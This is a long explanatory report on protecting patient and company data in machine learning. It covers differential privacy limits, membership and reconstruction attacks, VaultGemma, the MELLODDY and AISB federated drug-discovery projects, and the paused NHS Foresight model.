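| 0.5 | 0.16% | 62% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% | 13% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 75% |

In the earlier example of a pneumonia patient, the attack detected her membership 46 per cent of the time at this false positive rate. With ε = 1, no attack could detect her membership more than 0.27 per cent of the time, however many reference models the attacker trained. The limit applies to each record separately, so it protects the patients at highest risk, whom an audit that only measured averages would miss. With ε = 8, the guarantee would not rule out the original 46 per cent detection rate.

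Real attacks are often much less successful than the limit allows. *DIME* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, cites earlier work in which existing attacks failed against models fine-tuned on small datasets with standard values of ε. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of genomic data in which some attacks still worked when the noise was weak. A hospital that uses ε = 8 is relying on the weakness of current attacks, and would have to audit its model to see whether they fail.

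### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start on a collection of 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google applied differential privacy throughout training because using it only for fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected, and calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

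The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare VaultGemma's ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy limit may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. The largest proportional loss was in general knowledge, which fits how the guarantee works. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had not been trained on a fact that appeared in only one sequence,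 but can usually supply one that appeared in many.

A privately trained model may also invent an answer where it failed to learn one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write the text of some of these articles from their titles, choosing articles too recent to be in its original training data. For articles about recent AI products, 37.7 per cent of the model's claims were correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 did not improve its accuracy. A hospital that trained a model this way to write discharge summaries would want to check them for invented facts.

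### The unit of protection

When Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using some 14,000 passages that each appeared at least five times in The Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. VaultGemma also completed a hash, a random-looking string that software computes from a file, which it could not have worked out from general knowledge.

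Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. Removing each copy contributes a factor of e^ε, so five copies at ε = 2 have a combined limit of ε = 10, which allows almost anything. Hospital notes would have the same problem because they contain so many near-copies.

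The problem is more serious for a patient with many different records. If a hospital trains a model with ε = 1 for each scan, the same calculation gives ε = 50 for a patient with fifty scans. To limit that patient's ε to 1, the hospital could use ε = 0.02 for each scan or treat all of the patient's scans as one unit. The software would then include all of them or none in each training step and clip their combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna also recommend protecting whole users where developers know which data belongs to whom.

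Protecting whole patients rather than individual X-rays makes learning harder. One German collection has 193,361 chest X-rays from 54,176 patients, so each contribution would be hidden among less than a third as many units. Clipping would also remove the most data from patients with the longest histories, who are often the sickest.

De-identification can make this kind of protection impossible by removing the identifiers the software needs to group each person's records. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of chest X-rays, includes no patient identifiers. A random code for each patient would solve the problem without revealing names.

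### Medical images at different values of ε

*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, July 2024) measured how much accuracy models lose at different values of ε. They trained models on RadImageNet (1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images), about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of livers. The first two columns below use a score on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The last two show how well the area the model marked as liver or tumour overlaps the real one, with 100 as a perfect match.

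| ε | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver | Liver tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| 10⁹ (10¹² for RadImageNet) | 70.8 | 52.0 | 91.2 | 29.7 |
| No differential privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |

A strict privacy limit lowered accuracy by about seven points when the model was trained on over a million images, but with only a few thousand, the model was not much better than guessing. A hospital training a model on its own patients' data usually has closer to a few thousand images than a million.

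The noise in the row for ε = 10⁹ stopped an attack that rebuilds training images, even though a bound of e^(10⁹) limits nothing. Ziller and colleagues imagined several hospitals training a model together under a dishonest coordinator, who gives them a rigged model. Its first layer lets the coordinator calculate an image exactly by dividing one part of the gradient by another. The attack recovered nearly every image without noise, but none at the values in the fourth row.

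Reproducing a training record takes more information than recognising it, and the difference is especially large for images. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, an earlier draft of the paper, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) note that a membership attack has to extract one bit of information, while an image may contain several million.

A rough calculation shows the effect of this difference. Suppose a gradient contains one number for each of 50,000 pixels, and clipping reduces its total length to 1. A typical number is then about 0.0045. The noise that Ziller and colleagues used for RadImageNet at ε = 10¹² had a standard deviation of 0.054, twelve times as large. Someone trying to read the image pixel by pixel would therefore see mostly noise. Someone who already had the image could compare all 50,000 numbers with it. Most of the noise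 would cancel, leaving a signal about 18 times as strong as the remaining noise, and they could be almost certain that the image was there.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also warn that better attacks might succeed against weak noise, since there is no proof that they can't. At ε = 10¹⁵, their own attack recovered 39 per cent of the liver scans fairly accurately.

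The contrast between recovering everything and recovering nothing also depends on a very powerful attacker. When the coordinator couldn't force the hospitals to process images one at a time, the attack recovered fewer than 5 per cent of the RadImageNet images even without noise. Someone with only the finished model never sees the gradients used in the attack, so a hospital that publishes a model would probably gain less from weak noise than the experiment suggests.

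Weak noise also gives no useful guarantee against membership inference. Ziller and colleagues judged that this attack has very little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the image. The 2026 Munich audit, which shares a senior author with their paper, makes that judgment harder to accept. A hospital whose model was trained only on cancer patients would need a much smaller ε.

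### Recovering some of the accuracy

Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better starting point helps by fine-tuning models on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table gives the average AUC in per cent, where random guessing scores 50.

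| Starting point | No differential privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| 1.7 billion unlabelled web images | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Chest X-rays, without it | 87.1 | 82.1 |

A model already trained to read chest X-rays has less to learn from the private records, so the noise reduces its performance less. The two models pretrained on chest X-rays also used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of their lead. On two of the collections, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues roughly halved the remaining loss by training only a small add-on and leaving most parameters unchanged, so that the software added noise to fewer numbers.

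The best starting point was a model pretrained on 153,255 X-rays of Boston patients, but the privacy guarantee from later training does not cover those patients. Pretraining with differential privacy covers them too, but it lowered performance by another five points when the later training was limited to ε ≤ 1. However, the limit for the Boston X-rays was ε = 7.93, which is too large to restrict membership inference.

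### The other costs

Differential privacy tends to hurt accuracy most for rare conditions. If only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, a private model must be almost the same with or without that patient, so it can't learn much about the disease. The liver scans show a similar effect. At ε = 20 the model found most of the liver, which is large and present in every scan, but almost none of the tumours.

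There is less evidence on whether differential privacy affects some groups of patients more than others. Only five of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed examined this, and the results were mixed. In the experiments by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, patients aged 70 or over usually had the least accurate results. With the best starting point, a strict privacy limit lowered the worst-served group's score by 5.9 points, compared with 5.1 on average, so the extra harm was small. That comparison covered only age and sex, so it could have missed a larger effect on people with rare diseases. Recruiting more of these patients or pretraining on similar cases may help.

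Private training also takes more computing power, because the software must calculate and clip a gradient for every record and works best with very large batches. Google used 2,048 specialised chips for VaultGemma and about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Free software libraries reduce the engineering work, and Balle and McKenna (2025) announced one in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. A hospital still has to pay for the computing, but fine-tuning a model that someone else has pretrained costs far less than pretraining one as Google did.

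There is no agreement on how small ε must be. Most medical studies use values between 1 and 10, but a hospital could call its model differentially private even at 10⁹. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) instead describes the risk in terms of an attacker's true and false positive rates, which a hospital's board could understand more easily than ε.

*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) calculates the noise needed to keep the gap between the share of training-set members an attack finds and its false positive rate below a chosen size. A maximum gap of 10 percentage points would allow an attack to find 10.1 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A more detailed calculation for the same noise lowers that figure to 0.92 per cent. Anyone setting a limit this way should therefore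 ask for the figure at low false positive rates.

### What the limit does not cover

Differential privacy protects records only against inferences from the trained model. It does not protect a stolen database, a spreadsheet that someone uploads to a chatbot, or patient notes that a system retrieves while answering a question.

Differential privacy is also a weak defence against poisoning. It limits the influence of one false record, but an attacker can add many. If the limit is ε = 2 for each document, 250 poisoned documents have a combined limit of ε = 500. The noise added during training might still make an attack harder in practice, but Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical studies have mostly overlooked this question.

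The privacy limit also does not hide facts that are true of a whole population, such as the link between warfarin doses and genes. Most of the attack's advantage in the warfarin experiment came from that link, so even a very small ε would have left the advantage largely intact.

### Why hospitals seldom use it

Ziller and colleagues think that fear of losing accuracy probably explains why medicine has been slow to adopt differential privacy. The fear is reasonable, because Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical models often remain clinically useful at an ε of about 10 but lose a lot of accuracy at about 1. At 10, the privacy proof no longer limits membership inference, so a hospital would be accepting any loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee that does not cover the attack it was meant to stop.

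The people who decide whether to use a privacy limit may also notice its harms more easily than its benefits, because a missed tumour harms a patient whom the doctors know, while a successful privacy attack may never be discovered. Some privacy laws treat the removal of names and other identifiers as sufficient protection, so a hospital may have no legal reason to do more. The experiments on chest X-rays also used old records, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say that such models would need to be tested in clinical use before hospitals adopt them.

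Differential privacy is easiest to justify when a hospital wants to publish a model trained on patients who share a sensitive diagnosis. The hospital could start from a model pretrained on similar public scans, protect all of each patient's data together, aim for ε of about 1, and check accuracy for each patient group before release. For a general chest X-ray model that never leaves the hospital, five points of accuracy seems too much to lose for hiding little more than where someone had an X-ray.

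## Rival drug companies training one model

Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies trained shared models on their secret compound libraries in the MELLODDY project. They rejected differential privacy because it made the models too inaccurate. Instead, they used federated learning, in which each company keeps its data and sends out only updates to the model, and they added up the updates in a way that hid what each company had sent. The gains were small. Another group of companies, the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, has since tried federated learning on a different kind of secret data and reported larger gains.

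### Why competitors wanted to pool their data

Drug companies use laboratory tests called assays to measure, for example, whether a compound blocks a certain protein or poisons cells. A model trained on past results can predict how a new compound will behave, which helps chemists decide what to make next. But no company has enough results. Measurements would fill far less than 1 per cent of a table of all the compounds and assays, according to Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, which describes the MELLODDY platform.

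A rival's results would help a company train its model, but companies guard their results closely. They have not yet patented most of the compounds in those results, so a competitor who saw a promising structure might develop it first.

The EU's Innovative Medicines Initiative supported MELLODDY, whose members included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. For the main predictions, the companies used about 100 million measurements of some 20 million compounds in over 40,000 assays. They also trained on about 2 billion measurements from extra assays, mostly cruder screening tests, but did not use these to judge the models.

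### One round of training

MELLODDY's models had two parts. The "trunk" took a compound's fingerprint, a list of the chemical fragments it contains, and converted it into a list of numbers. The "head" used those numbers to predict the result of each assay. The companies trained one trunk together, and each company trained its own head on its own assays.

1. Every company starts with an identical copy of the trunk.
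2. Each company calculates a gradient for the trunk and its head from a batch of its own compounds.
3. The company adjusts its head straight away and tells nobody how. It disguises the trunk's gradient and sends it to a central server.
4. The server adds up the ten gradients and returns the total.
5. Every company makes the same adjustment to its trunk, so the copies stay identical.

Training one model took about 20 passes through the data, each with 50 or 80 batches, for a total of 1,000 to 1,600 rounds. At the speeds Oldenhof and colleagues report, this took 1.5 to 11 days.

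Rivals could have learned from a shared head which assays a company runs, and therefore which proteins and diseases it is working on. Sharing a head would also have brought little benefit, because two companies that study the same protein rarely test it in the same way. The trunk learns chemistry that is more general and useful to all the companies. The platform did allow companies to share a head by agreement for standard commercial tests, such as safety panels.

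### What an update can reveal

An update contains no compounds, but a company calculates it from compounds, and sometimes an attacker can reverse the calculation. MELLODDY's trunk has a column of parameters for each position in the fingerprint. If a batch contained only one compound, the gradient for column j would be

gⱼ = xⱼ · d

where xⱼ is 1 if the compound contains fragment j and 0 if it doesn't, and d is a list of numbers that depends on the prediction error. The columns for missing fragments would be all zeros, so anyone who saw the update could read off the compound's fragments. A chemist could then try to work out the structure.

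Most models don't give their data away so directly. An attacker who knows the model can instead start with a random guess x′ at the training record, calculate the update that x′ would have produced, and compare it with the real update g. They then adjust the guess to shrink the difference

‖∇L(x′) − g‖²

where ∇L(x′) is the gradient for the guess. After many repetitions, the guess may come to resemble the real record. This gets harder as batches grow, because many different sets of records could produce nearly the same total. On a rough calculation, a batch in MELLODDY contained tens of thousands of compounds.

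As with patient records, recognising a compound is easier than reconstructing one. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022), the project's own privacy assessment, found that membership inference was more than 90 per cent accurate when the attacker could see one company's update. With that access, a rival considering a compound could have checked whether the company had already tested it. Oldenhof and colleagues gave this risk their highest severity rating because it could expose a company's business strategy.

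### Adding up updates without seeing them

MELLODDY therefore used *secure aggregation*, in which the companies hide their updates behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total. Suppose three companies want to change one parameter by 4, −1 and 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its change and the other subtracts. All three also add a common mask that the server doesn't know.

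| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 4 | −1 | 6 | 9 |
| Mask agreed by A and B | +37 | −37 | | 0 |
| Mask agreed by A and C | +52 | | −52 | 0 |
| Mask agreed by B and C | | +18 | −18 | 0 |
| Common mask | +25 | +25 | +25 | 75 |
| What the server receives | 118 | 5 | −39 | 84 |

The server adds up the numbers it receives and returns 84. The companies know that the common mask contributed 75, so they subtract it and get 9, the true total. The server never learns the total or any company's update. In practice the masks are very large random numbers, and the software repeats the procedure for every parameter it sends.

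Company A can still subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C contributed 5 between them. It can't work out how much each contributed without help from one of them. With ten companies, nine would have to collude to learn the tenth's contribution.

Every participant also has to stay connected until the end of the round. If C disconnected before sending its number, the masks it had agreed with A and B would no longer cancel, and the total would be useless. Other versions of secure aggregation can recover from a dropped connection, but MELLODDY left that feature out and required all ten companies to stay connected.

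### How MELLODDY checked for leaks

Pejo and colleagues first listed the possible attackers (another company, or whoever ran the server) and what they might want (compounds, their activity, the proteins under study, or the model). They rated each attack by how much harm it would do and how likely it was to succeed. They concentrated on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a compound was in the training data, because it is the most basic attack. If it fails, more ambitious attacks will probably fail too.

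Secure aggregation did not completely stop membership inference. A member could still run the attack on the combined update and learn that *someone* had tested a compound, but not who. But if the attack detected a compound while C was taking part and stopped detecting it after C left, the compound probably belonged to C. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contract terms that let companies join or leave only in groups.

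An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform's security, and each company's own experts reviewed the findings. After that, at least three companies had to review any change to the code before it went live. The partners judged the remaining risks acceptable. Their judgment seems reasonable for companies that understood the system, though learning that one of nine rivals is interested in a compound has some value even without knowing which one.

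### Whether the gain justified the cost

All ten companies got better predictions from the joint models than from models trained on their own data. Typically, the joint models were 4 per cent better at classifying compounds as active or inactive and 2 per cent better at estimating how active they were. They could also make confident predictions for a 10 per cent wider range of compounds.

These percentages measure how much of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score the joint model closed. If a company's own model scored 0.60 out of 1, a 4 per cent improvement would raise it to 0.616. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less, according to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. Gains there are probably the most useful,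 because nearly every drug project needs such tests, whatever the disease.

NVIDIA, whose processors MELLODDY used, put the project's cost at $20 million over three years, or about $2 million for each of the ten companies before any public funding. Hugo Ceulemans, who led the project, estimated that bringing one drug to market costs close to $2 billion. The project would therefore have paid for itself if it saved the companies a combined 1 per cent of the cost of one drug.

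It is hard to know whether the project was worth its $20 million cost. The companies measured how well the models predicted assay results, but a better prediction has value only if it changes which compounds chemists make. About 90 per cent of the drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail, often for reasons that an early assay would not reveal. The $20 million also excludes the risk to the companies' secrets, which nobody has priced.

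Much of the cost came from doing this for the first time. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former colleague of Ceulemans who joined the early discussions, describes how painful it was to start the project. Computing in the third year cost only $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per company. Judged only on its measured gains, MELLODDY was probably not worth the money as a one-off project, but repeating it could have been.

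### The AI Structural Biology Network

The AISB Network uses data on the three-dimensional structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. Public models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 can predict these structures but have had few examples to learn from. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris is the Berlin company that runs the federated system.

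The network's early members included AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. In October 2025, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in the network's first training project, as Apheris announced in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). The network now has nine members, but only these five supplied data. They used more than 20,000 private structures to fine-tune OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University.

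They held back another 1,056 structures to test the resulting model, AISB-1-Fed. The scores below come from DeepTech's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Model | Accurate shape where protein and drug meet | Drug molecule in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3, before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| AISB-1-Fed | 52.1% | 46.8% |

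On public benchmarks, Boltz-2 and its competitors put over 75 per cent of drug molecules in the right position. Their much lower scores here suggest that those benchmarks resemble the public training data too closely to show how well the models handle new drugs.

The companies also fine-tuned a control model only on recent public structures. It did clearly worse than AISB-1-Fed, so the improvement didn't come only from newer public data. This result bears on a dispute about how much private data matters. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, told Callaway (2026) in February that there was still a lot of room to improve models with existing data. Corso has also seen clear improvements when fine-tuning models on drug companies' private data, according to DeepTech. The two views are compatible, since better design and better data can both help.

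However, the lead of 10 or 11 percentage points over Boltz-2 overstates what the companies gained by cooperating, because each could have gained something by fine-tuning OpenFold3 on its own structures. AISB-1-Fed also beat all the models fine-tuned on a single company's structures, and its lead over those models is the result that corresponds to MELLODDY's 4 per cent. The companies have not yet tested AISB-1-Fed on public benchmarks or against the newest models, so its lead may not extend beyond the kinds of compounds these five companies study.

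Training required a modest amount of computing. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that it took 80 high-end processors close to a month, which would cost about $230,000 at an assumed price of $4 per processor per hour. The models were too large to combine after every batch, so each company trained for ten steps before sending an update of about 2 gigabytes. No company could start the next round until the slowest had finished.

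According to DeepTech, the hardest part was getting five companies' files into the same format. Nobody could look at all the data, so each company had to check its own files against a shared specification.

In September 2026, the network announced a second project, AISB Bind, to train a model that predicts how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will train it on structures, measurements of binding strength and screening results. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen both took part in MELLODDY, and their return is modest evidence that they found it worthwhile.

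### Other ways to use private data

Companies can also trade access to a model for data. In September 2025, Eli Lilly opened 18 models to small biotechnology companies through a platform called TuneLab. Lilly trained the models on its own past test results, which it values at $1 billion. The small companies pay nothing, but they must contribute their own data through federated learning.

A public dataset could make these private collections less valuable. OpenBind, a project funded by the British government, aims to produce and publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules in five years, about 25 times as many as the five AISB companies used. It released its first data in August 2026. If OpenBind succeeds, companies may have risked their secrets for an advantage that lasted only a few years.

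### What could still go wrong

Secure aggregation protects the updates, but every member receives the finished model and can study it indefinitely. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on ordinary models that predict the properties of molecules. Two of the researchers had also worked on MELLODDY. The team identified 23 of the 859 molecules used to train one model, with no false positives, compared with 2 by guessing. By combining two attacks, they identified 53.

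The tests produced no false alarms, but they included only about 900 molecules from outside the training set, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a rival who tested a million such molecules would get 3,000 false alarms. Models trained on larger datasets also leaked less.

Krüger and colleagues found that rare types of molecule were the most exposed. In one dataset, only 5 per cent of the molecules stood out in a screening test, and a company would want to develop those. For some versions of the model, the attack found such molecules up to 20 times as often as molecules in general. Models that represented a molecule as a network of atoms, rather than a list of fragments, leaked the least and were usually no less accurate.

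The AISB companies tested AISB-1-Fed with membership and reconstruction attacks and found no leak that an attacker could use. The researchers add that an attacker would learn almost nothing new by confirming that a compound was in the training data, because that requires already having its full experimental structure. This is true of the compound itself, but a rival who had worked out the structure independently would learn that a competitor was pursuing the same idea.

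A member could also send corrupted updates. Oldenhof and colleagues set this risk aside because a member that cheated would damage its own model too, often more than anyone else's. This argument is weaker near the end of training, because a company that sent a false update in the last round could in principle subtract it from its own copy, leaving only the others' trunks damaged. MELLODDY's audited software would make that difficult, but it couldn't stop a company from entering false measurements. An honest mistake, such as using the wrong units in one assay, could also do damage.

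Secure aggregation makes the culprit harder to find. If company C in the example sent 600 instead of 6, the total would be 603. Companies A and B would both know something was wrong, but neither could tell which of the other two had caused it. Members could test for the cause by training without each company in turn and seeing when the problem disappears, but that would also let them work out whose compounds were whose, as when a company leaves the project.

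For the same reason, nobody can easily measure how much each member has contributed. A company could supply poor data and still receive the full benefit, and the members would have little basis for dividing the money if they sold the model.

Differential privacy, which adds noise, could protect the finished model. In joint training, developers usually apply it to a partner's whole dataset instead of single records, according to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026). With ten companies, the noise would have to hide about a tenth of the training data, which would probably eliminate a 4 per cent gain.

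### Company secrets and patient records

MELLODDY's members could read the risk analysis, send in their own experts and refuse to sign. They could also leave their most valuable compounds out of the training data. Each company risked its own secrets and received a better model in return. When hospitals train a model together, they negotiate and receive the model, but the risk falls on patients, some of whom may not know the model exists.

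Contracts also protect companies better than patients. A drug company can put a price on a leaked compound and sue the partner responsible, and patenting the compound would have made it public anyway. A patient's diagnosis may be sensitive for life, and compensation doesn't make it private again.

Secure aggregation protects drug companies better than it protects patients. An attacker can still learn that a compound was in the combined data, but not which company supplied it, which is most of the protection a company needs. Hiding which hospital supplied a patient's record helps her little if membership in the data alone reveals her diagnosis.

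## Foresight: keeping records and model inside a secure environment

In federated learning, partners keep their own records and exchange updates to the model. With Foresight, the records and the model were both meant to stay inside a secure data environment run by NHS England, the body that oversees England's health service. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model there on the de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, after doctors' organisations objected that it was using GP records collected for Covid research, and it was still on hold in the second half of 2026.

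### What the researchers built

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the events before it. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data from November 2018 to December 2023, with over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, such as diagnoses, procedures and vaccinations. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the researchers, reports 51 million patients and 13 billion events. That is fewer patients than in the case study but more events. The team may have dropped some patients while preparing the data, but that wouldn't explain the higher number of events.

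The researchers wanted data on the whole population so that the model could learn about minorities and rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in a million would appear in about 57 of these histories, while a single hospital might have one such patient or none. The size of the dataset may also help protect privacy, because each of these patients would stand out less.

*Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version trained on doctors' free-text notes from two London hospital trusts and on a public American dataset. The national version used coded records, and the team hoped to add notes, blood tests and scans later. Adding them would probably improve the predictions, but it would also raise the risk of leaks, because language models trained on clinical notes have reproduced far more of their training data than the small model trained on coded histories did in the Imperial College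 audit.

### Security and permission

The project's case for safety depended on controlling the model and the patient data. King's College London says both stayed under strict NHS control. NHS England adds that only approved researchers could see the data, and that Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computing, could not see the data, the model or its outputs.

De-identification was a weaker part of the case. According to ZME Science, Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told reporters that with such rich data nobody could be completely certain that a person couldn't be recognised. The same article reports that patients who had declined to share their GP records were left out, but this choice did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries.

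The doctors' complaint was mainly about permission. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that anyone was training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid research. Through a joint committee, they asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

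Each GP practice is the data controller for its patients' records, which means it decides what to share and is legally responsible for that decision (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). RCGP (2025) warned against using the data beyond its original scope. GPs also worry that patients who don't trust the system will tell their doctor less, which would harm their care and eventually the quality of the data.

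It is hard to say whether Foresight counted as Covid research. The case study lists uses beyond Covid as a future aim, and the researchers' preprint of August 2026 describes testing the model on "direct and indirect" Covid outcomes. But the May 2025 announcement described predicting hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses. In an ordinary study, a reviewer can tell the purpose from the analysis, but a model trained to predict every kind of event can serve almost any purpose. A promise to use the data only for Covid therefore does little to limit what the model learns, although it does restrict what researchers ask it.

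The public had little chance to object in advance. medConfidential (2025), which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, pointed out in its complaint to the ICO that the official register of data uses contained one line from 2020, which did not describe a project that began in 2023.

### Where the project stands

medConfidential's 2026 article *The Adolescent Health Study* gives the fullest recent account. It is openly hostile to the researchers, and its quotations from documents are more useful than its claims about motives. According to the preprint it quotes, when access stopped, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and calculated some overall results. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the environment.

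The preprint therefore contains no results, and outsiders still can't judge how well Foresight works. NHS England nevertheless credits it with "significant potential benefits" in its case study. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential reasonably asks what evidence the project's early publicity relied on.

The same group reports that eight other projects using the Covid data, but not Foresight, went to NHS England's independent advisory group after the dispute. It also says the ICO found that the data controller was NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, the institute whose centre arranged the researchers' access. The ICO's reasoning is hard to check. In September 2025, ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) recorded a request for the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, part of which the office withheld.

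The rules on Covid data have since changed, but this may not help Foresight. In November 2025, the government planned a formal direction to open the GP records to other research, according to MediFormatica, and medConfidential says it took effect in 2026. The direction's title, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it covers people who have agreed to join a study, and nobody asked the 57 million people in Foresight whether they wanted to join.

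The pause shows one advantage of keeping a model inside the secure environment. When NHS England closed off access, the researchers could no longer use the records or any version of the model. If they had already published the model file, NHS England could have stopped further training but not further use.

### How a secure data environment works

Secure data environments are also called trusted research environments or safe havens. According to DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, researchers log in and work on records they cannot download, and staff check any file before it leaves. Most British environments follow a set of principles called the Five Safes.

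| Principle | What someone has to decide | In Foresight's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Can we trust these researchers with the data? | Approved university researchers |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper and permitted use? | The point in dispute |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent copying? | NHS England's environment, on commercial cloud computers |
| Safe data | Have we removed what identifies people? | De-identified, but still rich enough to recognise some people |
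| Safe outputs | Could anything leaving reveal a person? | The team had not asked to export anything |

The output check works well for tables. Suppose a researcher wants to export a table of HIV cases by age and town, and one cell contains a single patient. Someone who knows a person of that age in that town with symptoms of HIV could guess who the patient is, so the checker asks the researcher to merge some age groups. Pairs of tables are harder to check. If one table shows 43 cases in a town and another shows 42 cases among people under 90, subtracting them reveals one patient aged 90 or over, although neither table looks dangerous by itself.

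*A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents SACRO, free software that helps staff check research outputs. Researchers type their usual commands, and SACRO runs a risk check alongside each one and reports the result to the staff. Its developers note that earlier tools, which applied fixed rules, could not deal with subtraction between tables.

These protections fail if there is another way out of the secure environment. UK Biobank's analysis platform let users download volunteers' health data, according to medConfidential, and copies later appeared online.

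### Why nobody can check a model by reading it

A checker can read a table with forty cells, but a trained model may have a billion parameters, none of which belongs to a single patient or has a meaning that a person could look up. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that seeing nothing revealing in a model is no reason to think it safe. The researchers found that the environments they studied had no mature process for checking models and relied on manual inspection that was probably inadequate.

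Some simple models can reveal more about patients than they appear to. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction by finding the most similar past patients, so the model file contains past patients' records. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of questions, and if it keeps splitting until only one patient is left at the end of a branch, that branch describes a single person.

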